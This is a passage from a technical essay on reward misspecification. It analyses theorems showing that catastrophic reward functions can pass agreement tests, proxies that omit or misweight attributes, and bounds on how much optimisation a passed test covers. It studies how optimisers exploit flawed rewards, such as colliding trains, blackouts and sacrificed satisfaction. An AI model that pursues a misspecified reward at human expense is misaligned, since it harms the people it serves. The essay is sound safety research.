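The bound also has a problem with scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that it measures regret against the overall size of the rewards, when it should use the difference between the best and worst totals the agent can achieve. When rewards are large but that difference is tiny, a loss that looks small may be nearly the whole difference, as with extinction at 0.50. They define a family of distances, also called STARC, for which the loss is at most a constant U times the distance times the achievable difference. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret.

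Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC correlated with regret at 0.778, and a STARC distance using the same type of average correlated at 0.856. But STARC distances depend on how the environment responds to actions, and estimating them from samples can give poor results. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order.

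The constant U can also be large. On the railway, the same STARC distance between f and g is about 0.005, but optimising g loses everything at stake, so U must be at least 200. Each extra switch raises that minimum by about 40% if the spread of f stays the same.

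## Catastrophic functions that pass the test

On the 20-switch railway, a function that was wrong in one setting out of about a million still caused a collision. A developer could tighten the test to allow only one error in a billion, or fewer. Cross and colleagues asked whether any limit is strict enough to rule out a disaster. They set aside the statistics of sampling by assuming that training guarantees a β within the chosen limit, so their theorems concern what a small β would prove if the developer knew it for certain.

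### Optimisers

Ω_k(g, p) is the distribution that an optimiser of power k produces when it starts from a distribution p and aims at g. The proofs rely mainly on the condition that expected g approaches its highest value as k goes to infinity. The probability of any region where g stays at least a fixed amount below its maximum therefore goes to zero. If the maximum of g is 1, and g is at most L < 1 throughout a region with probability q, then expected g is at most 1 − (1 − L)q, so q is at most (1 − expected g)/(1 − L). For example, if L is 0.95 and the optimiser has raised expected g to 0.999, the region has a probability of at most 2%.

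Under the Boltzmann optimiser, expected g rises with k at a rate equal to the variance of g, so it never falls. This optimiser is also the most economical one, in a precise sense. Let KL(q‖p) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q departs from p, which is zero only when the two are identical. Write p_k for the Boltzmann distribution and Z for the average of e^(k·g) under p. Then for any q,

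E_q[g] − KL(q‖p)/k = (ln Z)/k − KL(q‖p_k)/k.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from p tries to maximise the left side. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it vanishes when q = p_k. So no other distribution matches p_k's expected g with a smaller departure from p. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that control theorists had this solution by 2005 to 2007, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

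The definition also admits much cruder processes. Best-of-m qualifies, with k = m − 1, and so does a "jump" optimiser that moves all the probability to one top-scoring state as soon as k is above zero. (Best-of-m and the Boltzmann optimiser cannot reach a state that has no probability at the start, so they meet the definition only if p covers the top of g. The jump optimiser needs no such help.)

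### Catastrophe for every optimiser

The formal definition of an η-catastrophic function is strict. For every optimiser and every starting distribution, it requires

lim sup E[f] ≤ η as k → ∞,

where the expectation is taken under Ω_k(g, p) and η is below the highest human value. The limit superior is the highest level that expected human value keeps returning to, or closing in on, as k grows. A temporary gain at moderate k therefore doesn't count in g's favour, and a temporary dip doesn't count against it.

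In a finite world, g is η-catastrophic exactly when every state with g's top score has a human value of at most η. If some top-scoring state y had a human value f(y) above η, the optimiser that jumps to y would end with that value. If there is no such state, every optimiser moves all its probability onto states with a human value of at most η.

Cross and colleagues interpret the words "every optimiser" as a concession to the developers, who could steer the agent towards any optimiser they liked and still get a catastrophic outcome. This strict definition makes it more alarming that a catastrophic function can pass a test. But it also makes a test that excludes catastrophic functions less reassuring, because a function with one acceptable optimiser does not count as catastrophic, even if most of its optimisers are disastrous.

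### A threshold in finite worlds

Suppose the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and the test distribution makes them equally likely. This test has no tolerance, so any difference between g and f counts as a disagreement, and g passes if β is at most the limit. By Theorem 4.1, if f is not constant and people rate no state at exactly 1, a catastrophic function can pass if and only if the limit is at least 1/|X|.

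The proof uses the fact that a single wrong state makes β equal to 1/|X|. If the limit on β is below 1/|X|, only f itself passes, and optimising f leads to the best states. If the limit is 1/|X| or more, a function g also passes if it equals f everywhere except at a worst state y, where g(y) = 1. All other scores are below 1, so y is the only top-scoring state and every optimiser of g ends there.

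The threshold for excluding η-catastrophic functions is 1/|X| for every η from the minimum of f up to just below its maximum, so aiming only to avoid milder disasters doesn't help. Below this threshold the developer has f itself, and at or above it a totally catastrophic function can pass the test.

The construction also works when the states are not equally likely. A catastrophic function can then pass whenever the limit is at least the probability of the worst state, which was 0.01 for deleted files in the file-tidying example. A tester who knew which state was worst could make it more probable, but could also just look up g for that state.

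### The railway junction

At the two-switch junction, people rate the middle two settings below the best one because an unnecessary turn delays a train.

| Setting | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Here 1/|X| is 0.25, so g passes any test with a limit of 25% or more. Starting from equal probabilities, the Boltzmann optimiser gives these results:

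| k | Chance of collision, optimising g | Expected f, optimising g | Expected f, optimising f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Human value falls from the start because g and f are slightly negatively correlated across these four settings. In the file-tidying example, the optimiser did some good at first.

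A limit below 25% would rule this g out, and a tester could reach it by checking all four settings. With 20 switches, the limit has to be below about 1 in a million. Establishing that takes about 3.14 million random judgements with no disagreements, three times as many as checking every setting once. At ten seconds a judgement and 2,000 working hours a year, checking every setting would take one person about a year and a half, and the random test would take more than four years.

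Random draws are inefficient here because they repeat settings, and 3.14 million of them miss about 52,000 settings on average. The certificate still holds for a g that the developer fixed in advance, since its one error has only a 5% chance of being among the missed settings. But anyone who chose g after seeing the sample could place an error there. The tester would need about 17.7 million draws to be 95% confident of covering every setting.

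Each extra switch doubles the number of inputs to check. A software-testing tutorial from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, uses a system with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible inputs. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 24,000 years of full-time work. Software testers avoid this with covering arrays, small sets of tests that include every combination of settings for any few switches. An example in the tutorial covers all 960 ways to set three switches out of ten with only 13 tests. Those tests must catch any fault that a particular setting of three switches is enough to trigger. But if g is wrong at only one of the 1,024 settings of all ten switches, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, the 13 tests have only a 1.3% chance of including it.

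### Perfect states and the problem of ties

Theorem 4.2 allows for perfect states, meaning states that people rate at exactly 1. If f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic function can pass if and only if the limit is at least

(number of perfect states + 1) / |X|.

No score can exceed 1, so if g agreed with f on even one perfect state, that state would share the top score and some optimiser would end there. A catastrophic g must therefore be wrong on every perfect state. It must also be wrong on at least one other state. Otherwise its top-scoring states would be worst states of f with their scores unchanged. Every other state that isn't perfect would also keep its score, which could be no higher, so f would take only two values. Changing f to 0 on every perfect state and to 1 on one worst state gives a catastrophic function with the minimum number of errors, which is one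 more than the number of perfect states.

The difference can be large. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,048,576 railway settings are perfect and one, a collision, is worth 0. The limit then only has to be below about 1 in 1,050, which the tester can establish with about 3,100 clean judgements instead of 3.14 million. Cross and colleagues find the result intuitive, since people who regard many states as excellent have less reason to be particular about which state they end up in.

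The gain depends heavily on the strict definition of catastrophe. A function g that matches f everywhere except at the collision, which it scores at 1, has a β of about 1 in a million, so it would almost certainly pass a test of 3,100 cases. It is not catastrophic under the definition, because the collision shares the top score with 1,000 perfect settings. The result of heavy optimisation depends on how the optimiser handles the tie.

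| Optimiser | Final chance of collision | Final expected f |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, all settings equally likely at the start | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Boltzmann, collision 1,000 times likelier at the start than all the perfect settings together | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Jump to a perfect setting | 0 | 1 |
| Jump to the collision | 1 | 0 |

The Boltzmann optimiser preserves the relative probabilities of tied states, so its result depends on where it starts. A developer would presumably want to exclude any g that could lead even one optimiser to a catastrophic result. The threshold for excluding every such g is 1/|X|, regardless of the number of perfect states. This is because an error on a single state can produce the tie, and any lower limit excludes every function except f.

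Either of two small changes to the set-up also removes the gain, even under the strict definition. First, if people rate the best settings at 0.999 instead of 1, there are no perfect states, so Theorem 4.1 applies and the threshold drops from about 1 in 1,050 to about 1 in a million. Second, the test could allow a tolerance, as any test with human raters must. With α = 0.01, g could score every perfect setting at 0.99 without any disagreement, so that only the collision gets the top score. I would therefore treat 1/|X| as the threshold that matters in practice.

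### No threshold in continuous worlds

In the continuous version, a state of the world is a list of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. Cross and colleagues have in mind the coordinates of a fixed number of atoms in a box, so 100 atoms would need d = 300. Value functions must be continuous and must reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The test now has a tolerance α and draws its cases from a probability density, so each single point has probability zero. Theorem 5.1 states that for every f, every density, every positive tolerance and every positive limit on β, some catastrophic function passes.

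The proof builds the function in four steps.

1. Clamp f. Choose a small number λ, equal to α/2 or 1/4, whichever is less. Raise every value of f below λ to λ, and lower every value above 1 − λ to 1 − λ. No value moves by more than α/2, so this causes no disagreements.
2. Add a spike up. Take a worst state b, where f is 0. Within a distance δ of b, let g rise in a straight line from the clamped value at the edge to 1 at b itself.
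3. Add a spike down. Around some other state a, let g fall in the same way to 0. This spike does no harm, but g must reach 0 somewhere to be an allowed value function.
4. Shrink δ until the two spikes do not overlap and their combined probability under the test distribution is below the limit.

The resulting function is continuous, passes the test and has its only maximum at b. Every optimiser therefore concentrates its probability closer and closer to b. Since f is continuous and f(b) = 0, expected human value goes to 0.

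Suppose the state of the world is the share x of a city's homes that have electricity, with f(x) = x. The tester uses a uniform distribution, a tolerance of 0.1 and a limit of 1% on β. Then λ is 0.05. Put the upward spike at x = 0, a total blackout, and the downward one at x = 0.5, each with δ = 0.003. Together they cover 0.9% of the range, so g passes. Outside the spikes, g and f never differ by more than 0.05. The Boltzmann optimiser, starting from the uniform distribution, gives approximately these results:

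| k | Chance of being in the blackout spike | Expected f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Reducing the limit on β only makes the spikes narrower. Under a density, the probability of a ball shrinks to zero as the ball shrinks, so some δ is always small enough. Reducing α only makes the clamping gentler, and any positive amount is enough because the spike at b only has to be higher than everything else.

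The tolerance also explains why perfect states give no protection here, although every f in this version has at least one. Clamping lowers g slightly below 1 at all of them, but the change is within the tolerance and so adds no disagreements. With a tolerance of exactly zero, a catastrophic g would have to disagree with f on every perfect state, so it could pass only if the limit exceeded their total probability. If people rated 10% of states as perfect, a limit of 10% would exclude every catastrophic function but would still admit functions that ruin some optimisers.

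### What more precision buys

If β is zero and the test distribution gives some probability to every neighbourhood, then by continuity g is within α of f everywhere. The worst-case error ε is at most α, and maximising g loses at most 2α. At any positive β, however small, a catastrophic function can pass. Reducing β from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion therefore makes errors much rarer under the test distribution but brings a developer no closer to excluding catastrophe.

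A finite world does have a threshold, but a test meets it only by ruling out even a single wrong state. As the states become finer, the threshold shrinks towards zero and the finite result approaches the continuous one. If each of the d coordinates has 1,000 steps, the world has 1,000^d states. The threshold is then one in a million for d = 2, one in 10^30 for d = 10, and one in 10^900 for 100 atoms (d = 300). It therefore makes little difference to a tester whether the real world is continuous or has an enormous but finite number of states.

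These theorems show only that such functions exist. Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked function is not particularly natural and that they have not shown that training is likely to produce one. A follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, explains why a general preference for simple functions is not enough to determine how likely that is.

### The premises behind the theorems

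Both definitions of catastrophe describe what happens as optimisation increases without bound. Cross and colleagues chose this case because they worry about agents that repeatedly improve themselves. In the electricity example, an optimiser that stopped at k = 100 would have left the city far better off than it started. A stricter test postpones the collapse, but k rises slowly as the limit shrinks. With a limit of 1%, the blackout spike holds half the probability at k ≈ 159, and making the limit a thousand times smaller raises this only to k ≈ 309.

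The optimiser must also be able to reach the bad state. If a mechanical lock prevents both trains from turning, the collision is no longer an available state, and the g in the railway table does no harm. The set X should therefore contain only states the system could bring about, including any it could reach by breaking the lock.

Theorem 5.1 puts no limit on how steeply g may rise. In the electricity example, f has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the blackout spike has a slope of about 317. The same difficulty is known in research on recovering functions from samples. In *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of that field, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) use the term "fooling function" for one that misleads any method based on a given set of sample points. In their introductory example, the unknown function is defined on a circle of length 1 and has a slope of at most 1. The distance to the nearest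 sample point is a fooling function here. It and its negative are both zero at every sample, so no method can tell them apart from the samples. But because the slope is limited, the best method with N evenly spaced points is never off by more than 1/(2N).

If the difference between g and f obeyed that limit, exact agreement on 100 evenly spaced cases would cap ε at 0.005, which would rule out the spike. With more dimensions, however, a catastrophic spike can be less steep. When d = 10, a ball of radius 0.25 inside the box holds only about 2.4 millionths of the volume, so a spike that wide, with a slope of about 4, could pass a very strict test.

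The last premise is that the test distribution has a density. Suppose the tester instead asks about the total blackout in half of all cases. Any g that passes with a limit below 50% must then score the blackout within α of 0. If the blackout is the only worst state, g can no longer be fully catastrophic. But this helps the developer very little, because the spike can move to a neighbouring state. A spike centred on x = 0.01 would lead every optimiser to a city where 1% of homes have electricity. Cross and colleagues point out that, for every η above zero, η-catastrophic functions still pass even if the tester asks only about the worst state.

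## Agreement on what matters but not on how much

The spikes in those proofs put an error in a tiny region chosen without regard to what people value. People who write down goals tend to make more ordinary mistakes. They leave out something they care about, or they include everything but misjudge how much each thing matters relative to the others. To study such mistakes, researchers treat value as built from attributes, which are features of the world that people want more of, such as health, beauty or the number of meals a restaurant serves.

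### When g leaves an attribute out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a state by a list of attribute levels. Human value rises with every attribute, but so do the resources needed to reach the state. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be at their maximum. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The learned function g rises with the attributes it includes and does not depend on the rest. The philosopher Sven Neth calls such a function a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

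In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Human value f is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement, so g is the sum of those two. Suppose that every floor is 0, that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and that the optimiser raises revenue and engagement together by lowering the other two.

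| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | g | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated their example and saw the same rise and fall. Human value eventually dropped below its starting level, whichever two attributes they put into g.

The last row illustrates a general result. If optimisation settles on one state, every attribute missing from g is at its floor there. If a missing attribute were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing g and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that g includes. That would raise g, so the original state could not have been the best one for g. The argument applies only when the attributes compete for the same resources, since an optimiser gains nothing by destroying diversity that takes no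 resources to keep.

An attribute can fall to its minimum without making people worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the final state may be optimal, and Neth gives an example where it is. Let f = x + 2y be the value to people and g = y be the function that is optimised, where x and y are at least 0 and x + y is at most 5. Optimising g leads to y = 5 and x = 0. This state also maximises f, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much to f.

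To guarantee that value falls, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of human value, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, if the system pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worse than that level. Compactness holds exactly when low enough floors make the outcome arbitrarily bad. That is, for every level of value, every subset proxy and every missing attribute, there is some floor below which optimising g ends at or under that level. Diminishing returns are a typical source of Compactness, because each further unit of an attribute then adds less value for the resources it uses.

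### Neth's objections and his alternative conditions

The first of Neth's two objections is that the theorem describes what would happen if floors were low, and real floors may be high. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with true value f = x + y and proxy g = x. A state is possible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and both floors are 0. Optimising g leads to x of about 4.25 and y = 0. A world that started with 2 of each ends up slightly better off, because its value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in this example, so it can't by itself explain why optimising a proxy makes things worse. If beauty could fall to −10, the same optimisation would end with a value of about −5.7.

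The second objection is that Compactness excludes every f with a lowest possible value. If f is never below 0, all affordable states have a value of at least 0. The set of affordable states is unbounded, because lowering an attribute never makes a state unaffordable, so Compactness fails. The f in an agreement test runs from 0 to 1, so the theorem never applies to it. But bounded functions can lose value in the same way. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. Optimising g then ends at 0.986 when 0.999 was available, and with beauty's floor at −10 it would end at 0.003.

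He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance requires that in every best affordable state, at least one missing attribute is above its floor. Optimising g drives all the missing attributes to their floors, so it cannot end in a best state.
- Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute is above its floor today, and that every affordable state with this attribute at its floor is worse than today. Optimising g then leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

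The example with happiness and beauty separates the two.

| Start | f at the start | f after optimising g | Best available f | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | holds | fails |
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | holds | holds |

Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how people rank the states. Both therefore still hold when we compress f into the range from 0 to 1. Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it explains, since it explicitly includes the claim that losing some missing attribute would be worse than the present. But a developer can argue about that claim for a particular attribute, which is harder with Compactness. Neither condition indicates how soon the harm begins.

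Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe an assumption that removes the problem. If the system keeps every missing attribute at its current level, and g equals f with those levels filled in, then any gain in g is an equal gain in f. Neth doubts that this is practical. Developers often leave attributes out because they cannot measure them, which also makes those attributes hard to hold constant.

### When g has every attribute but the wrong weights

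Even if training captures everything people care about, the learned function may give those things the wrong weights. Neth mentions someone who knows that two things matter but not how much, and so simply adds them up. Cross and colleagues study this kind of error in general. They call g a trade-off proxy for f if it depends on the same attributes and, like f, is continuous and rises with each of them. The two functions can then differ only in how they trade one attribute against another.

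The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations from which the system cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. A trade-off proxy has its highest score on the frontier, because from any other point the system could raise the score by raising one attribute without lowering another. By Theorem 6.1, if the feasible combinations are bounded, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value of at most η.

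An optimiser can settle on the point where g is highest, which lies on the frontier, so an η-catastrophic g requires a frontier point worth at most η. To prove the converse, Cross and colleagues take any frontier point and build a g with its only maximum there. No feasible combination improves on this point by having more of something and no less of anything else. They can therefore draw a surface that separates the feasible combinations from those that would improve on the point in this way, and that touches the feasible ones only at the point itself. They give the whole surface one score and everything beneath it a lower one. With two attributes, the surface is a curve that can bend almost into a right angle at the chosen point.

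In their example, an AI agent spends a restaurant's budget and tries to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. The frontier is a curve that runs from a few excellent meals to many awful ones, and every point on it scores highest under some trade-off proxy. So a g that rewards satisfaction can still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve many awful meals.

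The attributes could also be the values of individual people, as Cross and his co-authors point out in their informal post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*. A g that counted everybody's interests might then choose a frontier point that leaves one person with as little as possible. They also concede that two attributes don't come close to covering what people want from a restaurant. An agent with only those two might fund the robbery of a richer restaurant, and the cause would be a missing attribute.

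The frontier can also leave out the best option if the scores are inaccurate. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), a paper on combining several imperfect reward functions, gives an example with two scores and options described by two coordinates. The truly best option is (0, 1/3), but (0, 0) beats it on both scores. The paper proves that no combination that rises with both scores can then select the best option.

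### The restaurant in numbers

Let a be satisfaction and b the number of meals, each measured in suitable units from the minimum the restaurant can provide. The budget limits a + b to at most 1. People's values are f = 2a + b, but training has produced g = a + 2b.

Optimising g leads to a = 0 and b = 1, where f is 1. The best available f is 2, at a = 1 and b = 0. On the frontier, a + b = 1 and f = 1 + a, so the lowest human value there is 1, and this g does as badly as any trade-off proxy can.

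If the restaurant wasted its whole budget, a, b and f would all be 0, but no trade-off proxy would lead it to do that. In this example, knowing that g has the right attributes guarantees at least half of the available value, whereas optimizing a spiked function can lose all of it.

How much the guarantee protects depends on the shape of the feasible set. Cross and colleagues prove that some trade-off proxy can be fully catastrophic for some f exactly when the set contains a point such that every other point is higher on at least one attribute and lower on at least one other. A rhombus with corners at (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) has two such points. With f and g as before, the lowest f in the rhombus is 1, at (0, 1), where g is highest, so maximising the same g is now fully catastrophic. Cross and colleagues consider such shapes possible but not very natural. They take the same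 view of shapes that exclude even partial catastrophes, such as a square, where one corner has the most of both attributes and every trade-off proxy is highest there.

### Comparisons that expose a wrong trade-off

Suppose the tester checks g with choices between two options that differ by Δa in satisfaction and Δb in meals. People choose the first option if 2Δa + Δb is positive, and g ranks it first if Δa + 2Δb is positive. If the differences (Δa, Δb) are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of pairs on which f and g disagree is the angle between the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), divided by 180 degrees. The cosine of this angle is 4/5, so it is about 36.9 degrees, and f and g agree on about 79.5% of pairs.

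That figure would not alarm many developers. It is higher than the one LM Arena's reward model achieved, although this calculation assumes no noise in people's choices.

The functions f and g disagree only when one option has more satisfaction and the other has more meals. People would give up as many as 2 units of meals for one more unit of satisfaction, but g falls if the restaurant gives up more than half a unit. A pair reveals this error only if it trades between 0.5 and 2 units of meals for each unit of satisfaction. If one option has more of both attributes, every trade-off proxy ranks the pair correctly, so the pair provides no evidence about the weights. The agreement rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

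| Pairs in the test | Agreement between f and g |
|---|---|
| One option has more of both attributes | 100% |
| Differences point equally in all directions | 79.5% |
| Both options are random feasible combinations | 66.7% |
| One option has more satisfaction, the other more meals, all such directions equally likely | 59.0% |
| Both options are on the frontier | 0% |

On the frontier, gaining one unit of satisfaction always means losing one unit of meals, so f and g rank every pair in opposite orders. An optimiser ends up on the frontier, but ordinary data may contain few cases from it. Well-run restaurants probably serve more meals and please more customers than badly run ones, so the two attributes may rise and fall together across the test cases. If the differences in meals and satisfaction follow a normal distribution with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, f and g agree on 93% of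 pairs, but this falls to 50% if the correlation is −0.8.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that weighted sums can predict outcomes such as graduate students' grades well even when the weights are not the best ones. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence for the weights. Economists face a related problem when they design pay, and Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. In an agreement test, more judgements reduce the random error in the estimated agreement rate, but they do not correct a g that weighs things wrongly.

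Numerical scores would expose this g sooner than choices do. If we halve both functions so that they run from 0 to 1, they differ by half the gap between a and b, and at a tolerance of 0.1 they disagree on 64% of the feasible combinations. The tester would need people who can score restaurants on a common scale, which is harder than choosing between two.

If the tester knows that g is a weighted sum, choices alone can rule out the bad outcome. With this budget, any g of the form wa + b leads to the best state if w is above 1 and to the worst frontier point if w is below 1. People's judgements correspond to w = 2, so w = 1.01 is harmless even though it is too low by almost half. At w = 1, f and g agree on 89.8% of pairs if the differences within pairs are equally likely to point in any direction. A weighted sum that agrees with f more often than that is safe to optimise here. Tests designed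 for linear values use this kind of structure.

But a trade-off proxy need not be a weighted sum. For example, g could equal f plus a bonus of 1,100 for each unit of b above 0.999. This g is continuous and rises with both attributes. At b = 1 the bonus is 1.1, which brings g to its maximum of 2.1, while f is only 1. The bonus affects just one in a million of the feasible combinations, so a test of 30,000 random ones would miss it about 97% of the time. Having the right attributes therefore limits how much value people can lose, but it does not make a steep error easier to find.

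A missing attribute can also be hard to detect. Suppose people weigh a number of attributes equally, g omits one of them, and differences between options are again equally likely to point in any direction. With 10 attributes, f and g agree on 89.8% of pairs, and with 100 they agree on 96.8%. The most revealing pair would differ only in the missing attribute, so that people had a preference and g gave a tie, but a tester would have to know what was missing to write such a pair deliberately. Checking the weights of known attributes is easier, because a tester can ask directly about exchanges at the rates the system will face. Random sampling can reveal a missing attribute only if it varies among the test cases, so a g that ignored robbery would pass if every restaurant in the test obeyed the law.

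## How much optimisation a passed test can cover

In the file-tidying example, human value collapsed only after the optimiser had made file deletion dozens of times more likely than it was in the test. This factor is the selection pressure, C. A developer who can limit C can turn a small disagreement rate into a guarantee about outcomes.

### The α + Cβ bound

Let p be the test distribution and p′ the distribution after optimisation, and suppose that no case is more than C times likelier under p′ than under p. The error region, where g and f differ by more than α, has probability β under p, so it has a probability of at most Cβ under p′. Inside this region the gap between g and f is at most 1, because both functions lie between 0 and 1. Outside it the gap is at most α. Therefore

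E_p′[|g − f|] ≤ α + Cβ.

The developer can record the average of g while the system runs and subtract α + Cβ to get a lower bound on average human value. By the same argument as for the 2ε bound, if the optimiser reaches the highest expected g possible within the factor C, average human value is at most 2(α + Cβ) below that of the best distribution within that factor. It may still be far below the value of the best state in the world.

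The file-tidying program meets the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about g. Here α = 0 and β = 0.01. At k = 10, C is 4.3, so the bound allows a gap of 0.043, which is the difference between the expected values of g (0.900) and f (0.857). At k = 50, C is 71 and the gap is 0.71.

After N clean judgements, the tester can be 95% confident that β is at most 3/N. The largest C that the test covers is then the acceptable gap minus the tolerance α, multiplied by N/3. With 30,000 clean judgements, a tolerance of 0.02 and an acceptable gap of 0.05, C can be as large as 0.03 × 10,000 = 300. A single disagreement in the sample would lower this to about 190. Because β depends only on g, the result covers every optimiser that stays within the limit on C, including those devised after the test.

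Counting only disagreements beyond a tolerance keeps small everyday errors from being multiplied by C. A tester who limited only the average error would have to multiply all of it by C. Since 30,000 judgements leave an uncertainty of 0.007 in the average error, even a sample average of zero would cover a C of only about 7.

Current reward models are far from these figures. LM Arena's upper limit on β is near 0.30, so even an acceptable gap of 0.5 would allow a C of only about 1.6, which is less than best-of-2.

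### How much pressure common optimisers apply

Best-of-m returns an error only if at least one of the m draws is an error, and the chance of that is at most mβ. The same argument works for any single case, so C is at most m. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses a tighter bound on the factor, (1 − (1 − p)^m)/p for an answer with probability p. This bound is close to m for rare answers and lower for common ones. For the deleted files, with p = 0.01 and m = 100, it is about 63.

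A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the test distribution, ranked by g. This multiplies the probability of everything in that fraction by 1/q, so C is 1/q. A program can imitate a quantilizer by drawing 3,000 answers and choosing at random among the ten with the highest scores. On average 3,000β of the draws are errors, and each has at most a one in ten chance of being chosen. The probability of choosing an error is therefore at most 300β, so C is at most 300.

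The Boltzmann optimiser's factor is e^(k·g)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(k·g) under p. If g is between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most e^k and Z is at least 1, so C is at most e^k. This limit can be very loose. For the file-tidying program at k = 10, it is 22,026, while the true C is 4.3. A developer who has estimated Z from a sample can use e^k/Z instead.

For a tolerance of 0.02 and an acceptable gap of 0.05, clean tests of different sizes cover the following:

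| Clean judgements | Largest C, or m in best-of-m | Smallest quantilizer fraction q | Largest k that e^k guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 3.3% | 3.4 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.33% | 5.7 |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 0.033% | 8.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.0033% | 10.3 |

Collecting ten times as many judgements allows ten times as many draws but adds only 2.3 to k. No row covers unlimited optimisation, so these guarantees do not contradict the theorems on catastrophic functions.

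C compares the optimised distribution with the test distribution, but a system may start from a different distribution. Suppose the tester took half the cases from a chatbot's own answers and half from other sources. Any answer is then at most twice as likely to come from the chatbot as from the test. C can therefore be up to twice as large as it would be if every test case came from the chatbot, so 30,000 clean judgements cover best-of-150 but not best-of-300. If the chatbot can write a kind of answer that had no chance of appearing in the test, C is infinite and the test covers nothing.

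### Deployments with many decisions

The acceptable gap of 0.05 allows 0.02 for ordinary inaccuracy and 0.03 for a chance of up to 3% that a decision falls in the error region, where g may be completely wrong. For a chatbot whose mistakes do limited harm, the average gap is what matters, and it stays within 0.05 however long the chatbot runs, provided the questions continue to resemble those in the test.

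If errors are irreversible, people care about the chance of ever making one. Over T decisions, that chance is at most T·C·β. If β is 1 in 10,000, this bound guarantees a chance of at most 3% only when T·C is at most 300.

| Decisions | Largest C per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 300 | 1 (no optimisation) |

The test does not cover more than 300 decisions, even for a system that picks its actions directly from the test distribution. A system that used the full factor of 300 each time, with an independent 3% chance of error per decision, would more likely than not make at least one error in 23 decisions. For some decisions, a 3% risk is far too high. To reduce the risk of a single decision at C = 300 to one in a million, the tester would need 900 million clean judgements.

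The factors can also multiply across steps. If people judge a whole plan, and the optimiser makes some action twice as likely at each of 20 steps, the plan made of those actions becomes 2^20 (about a million) times as likely. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example with a simulated diabetes patient. The reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained program tends to give slightly less insulin at each dose than the program it started from, and the patient's glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that, in general, almost no limit on changes to individual actions can guarantee an improvement.

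The developer can avoid the multiplication by selecting whole plans. A quantilizer that draws whole plans and picks from the top fraction q has a C of 1/q, whatever the number of steps. But the tester must then sample whole plans too, and people must judge each plan's consequences, which is harder than judging one answer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decision problems with many steps and finds that computing the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) takes only polynomial time, as in ordinary optimisation. It generalises a treatment of repeated games that assumed independent costs.

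### What a KL penalty limits

Developers who train with reinforcement learning usually set the weight of the penalty for KL divergence from the base policy (for a chatbot, the original language model) rather than setting C directly. In the exact solution, k is one divided by that weight. If g runs from 0 to 1 and the base policy supplied the test cases, a weight of 0.175 keeps C below about 300. At a weight of 0.05, the limit is e^20, or about 485 million.

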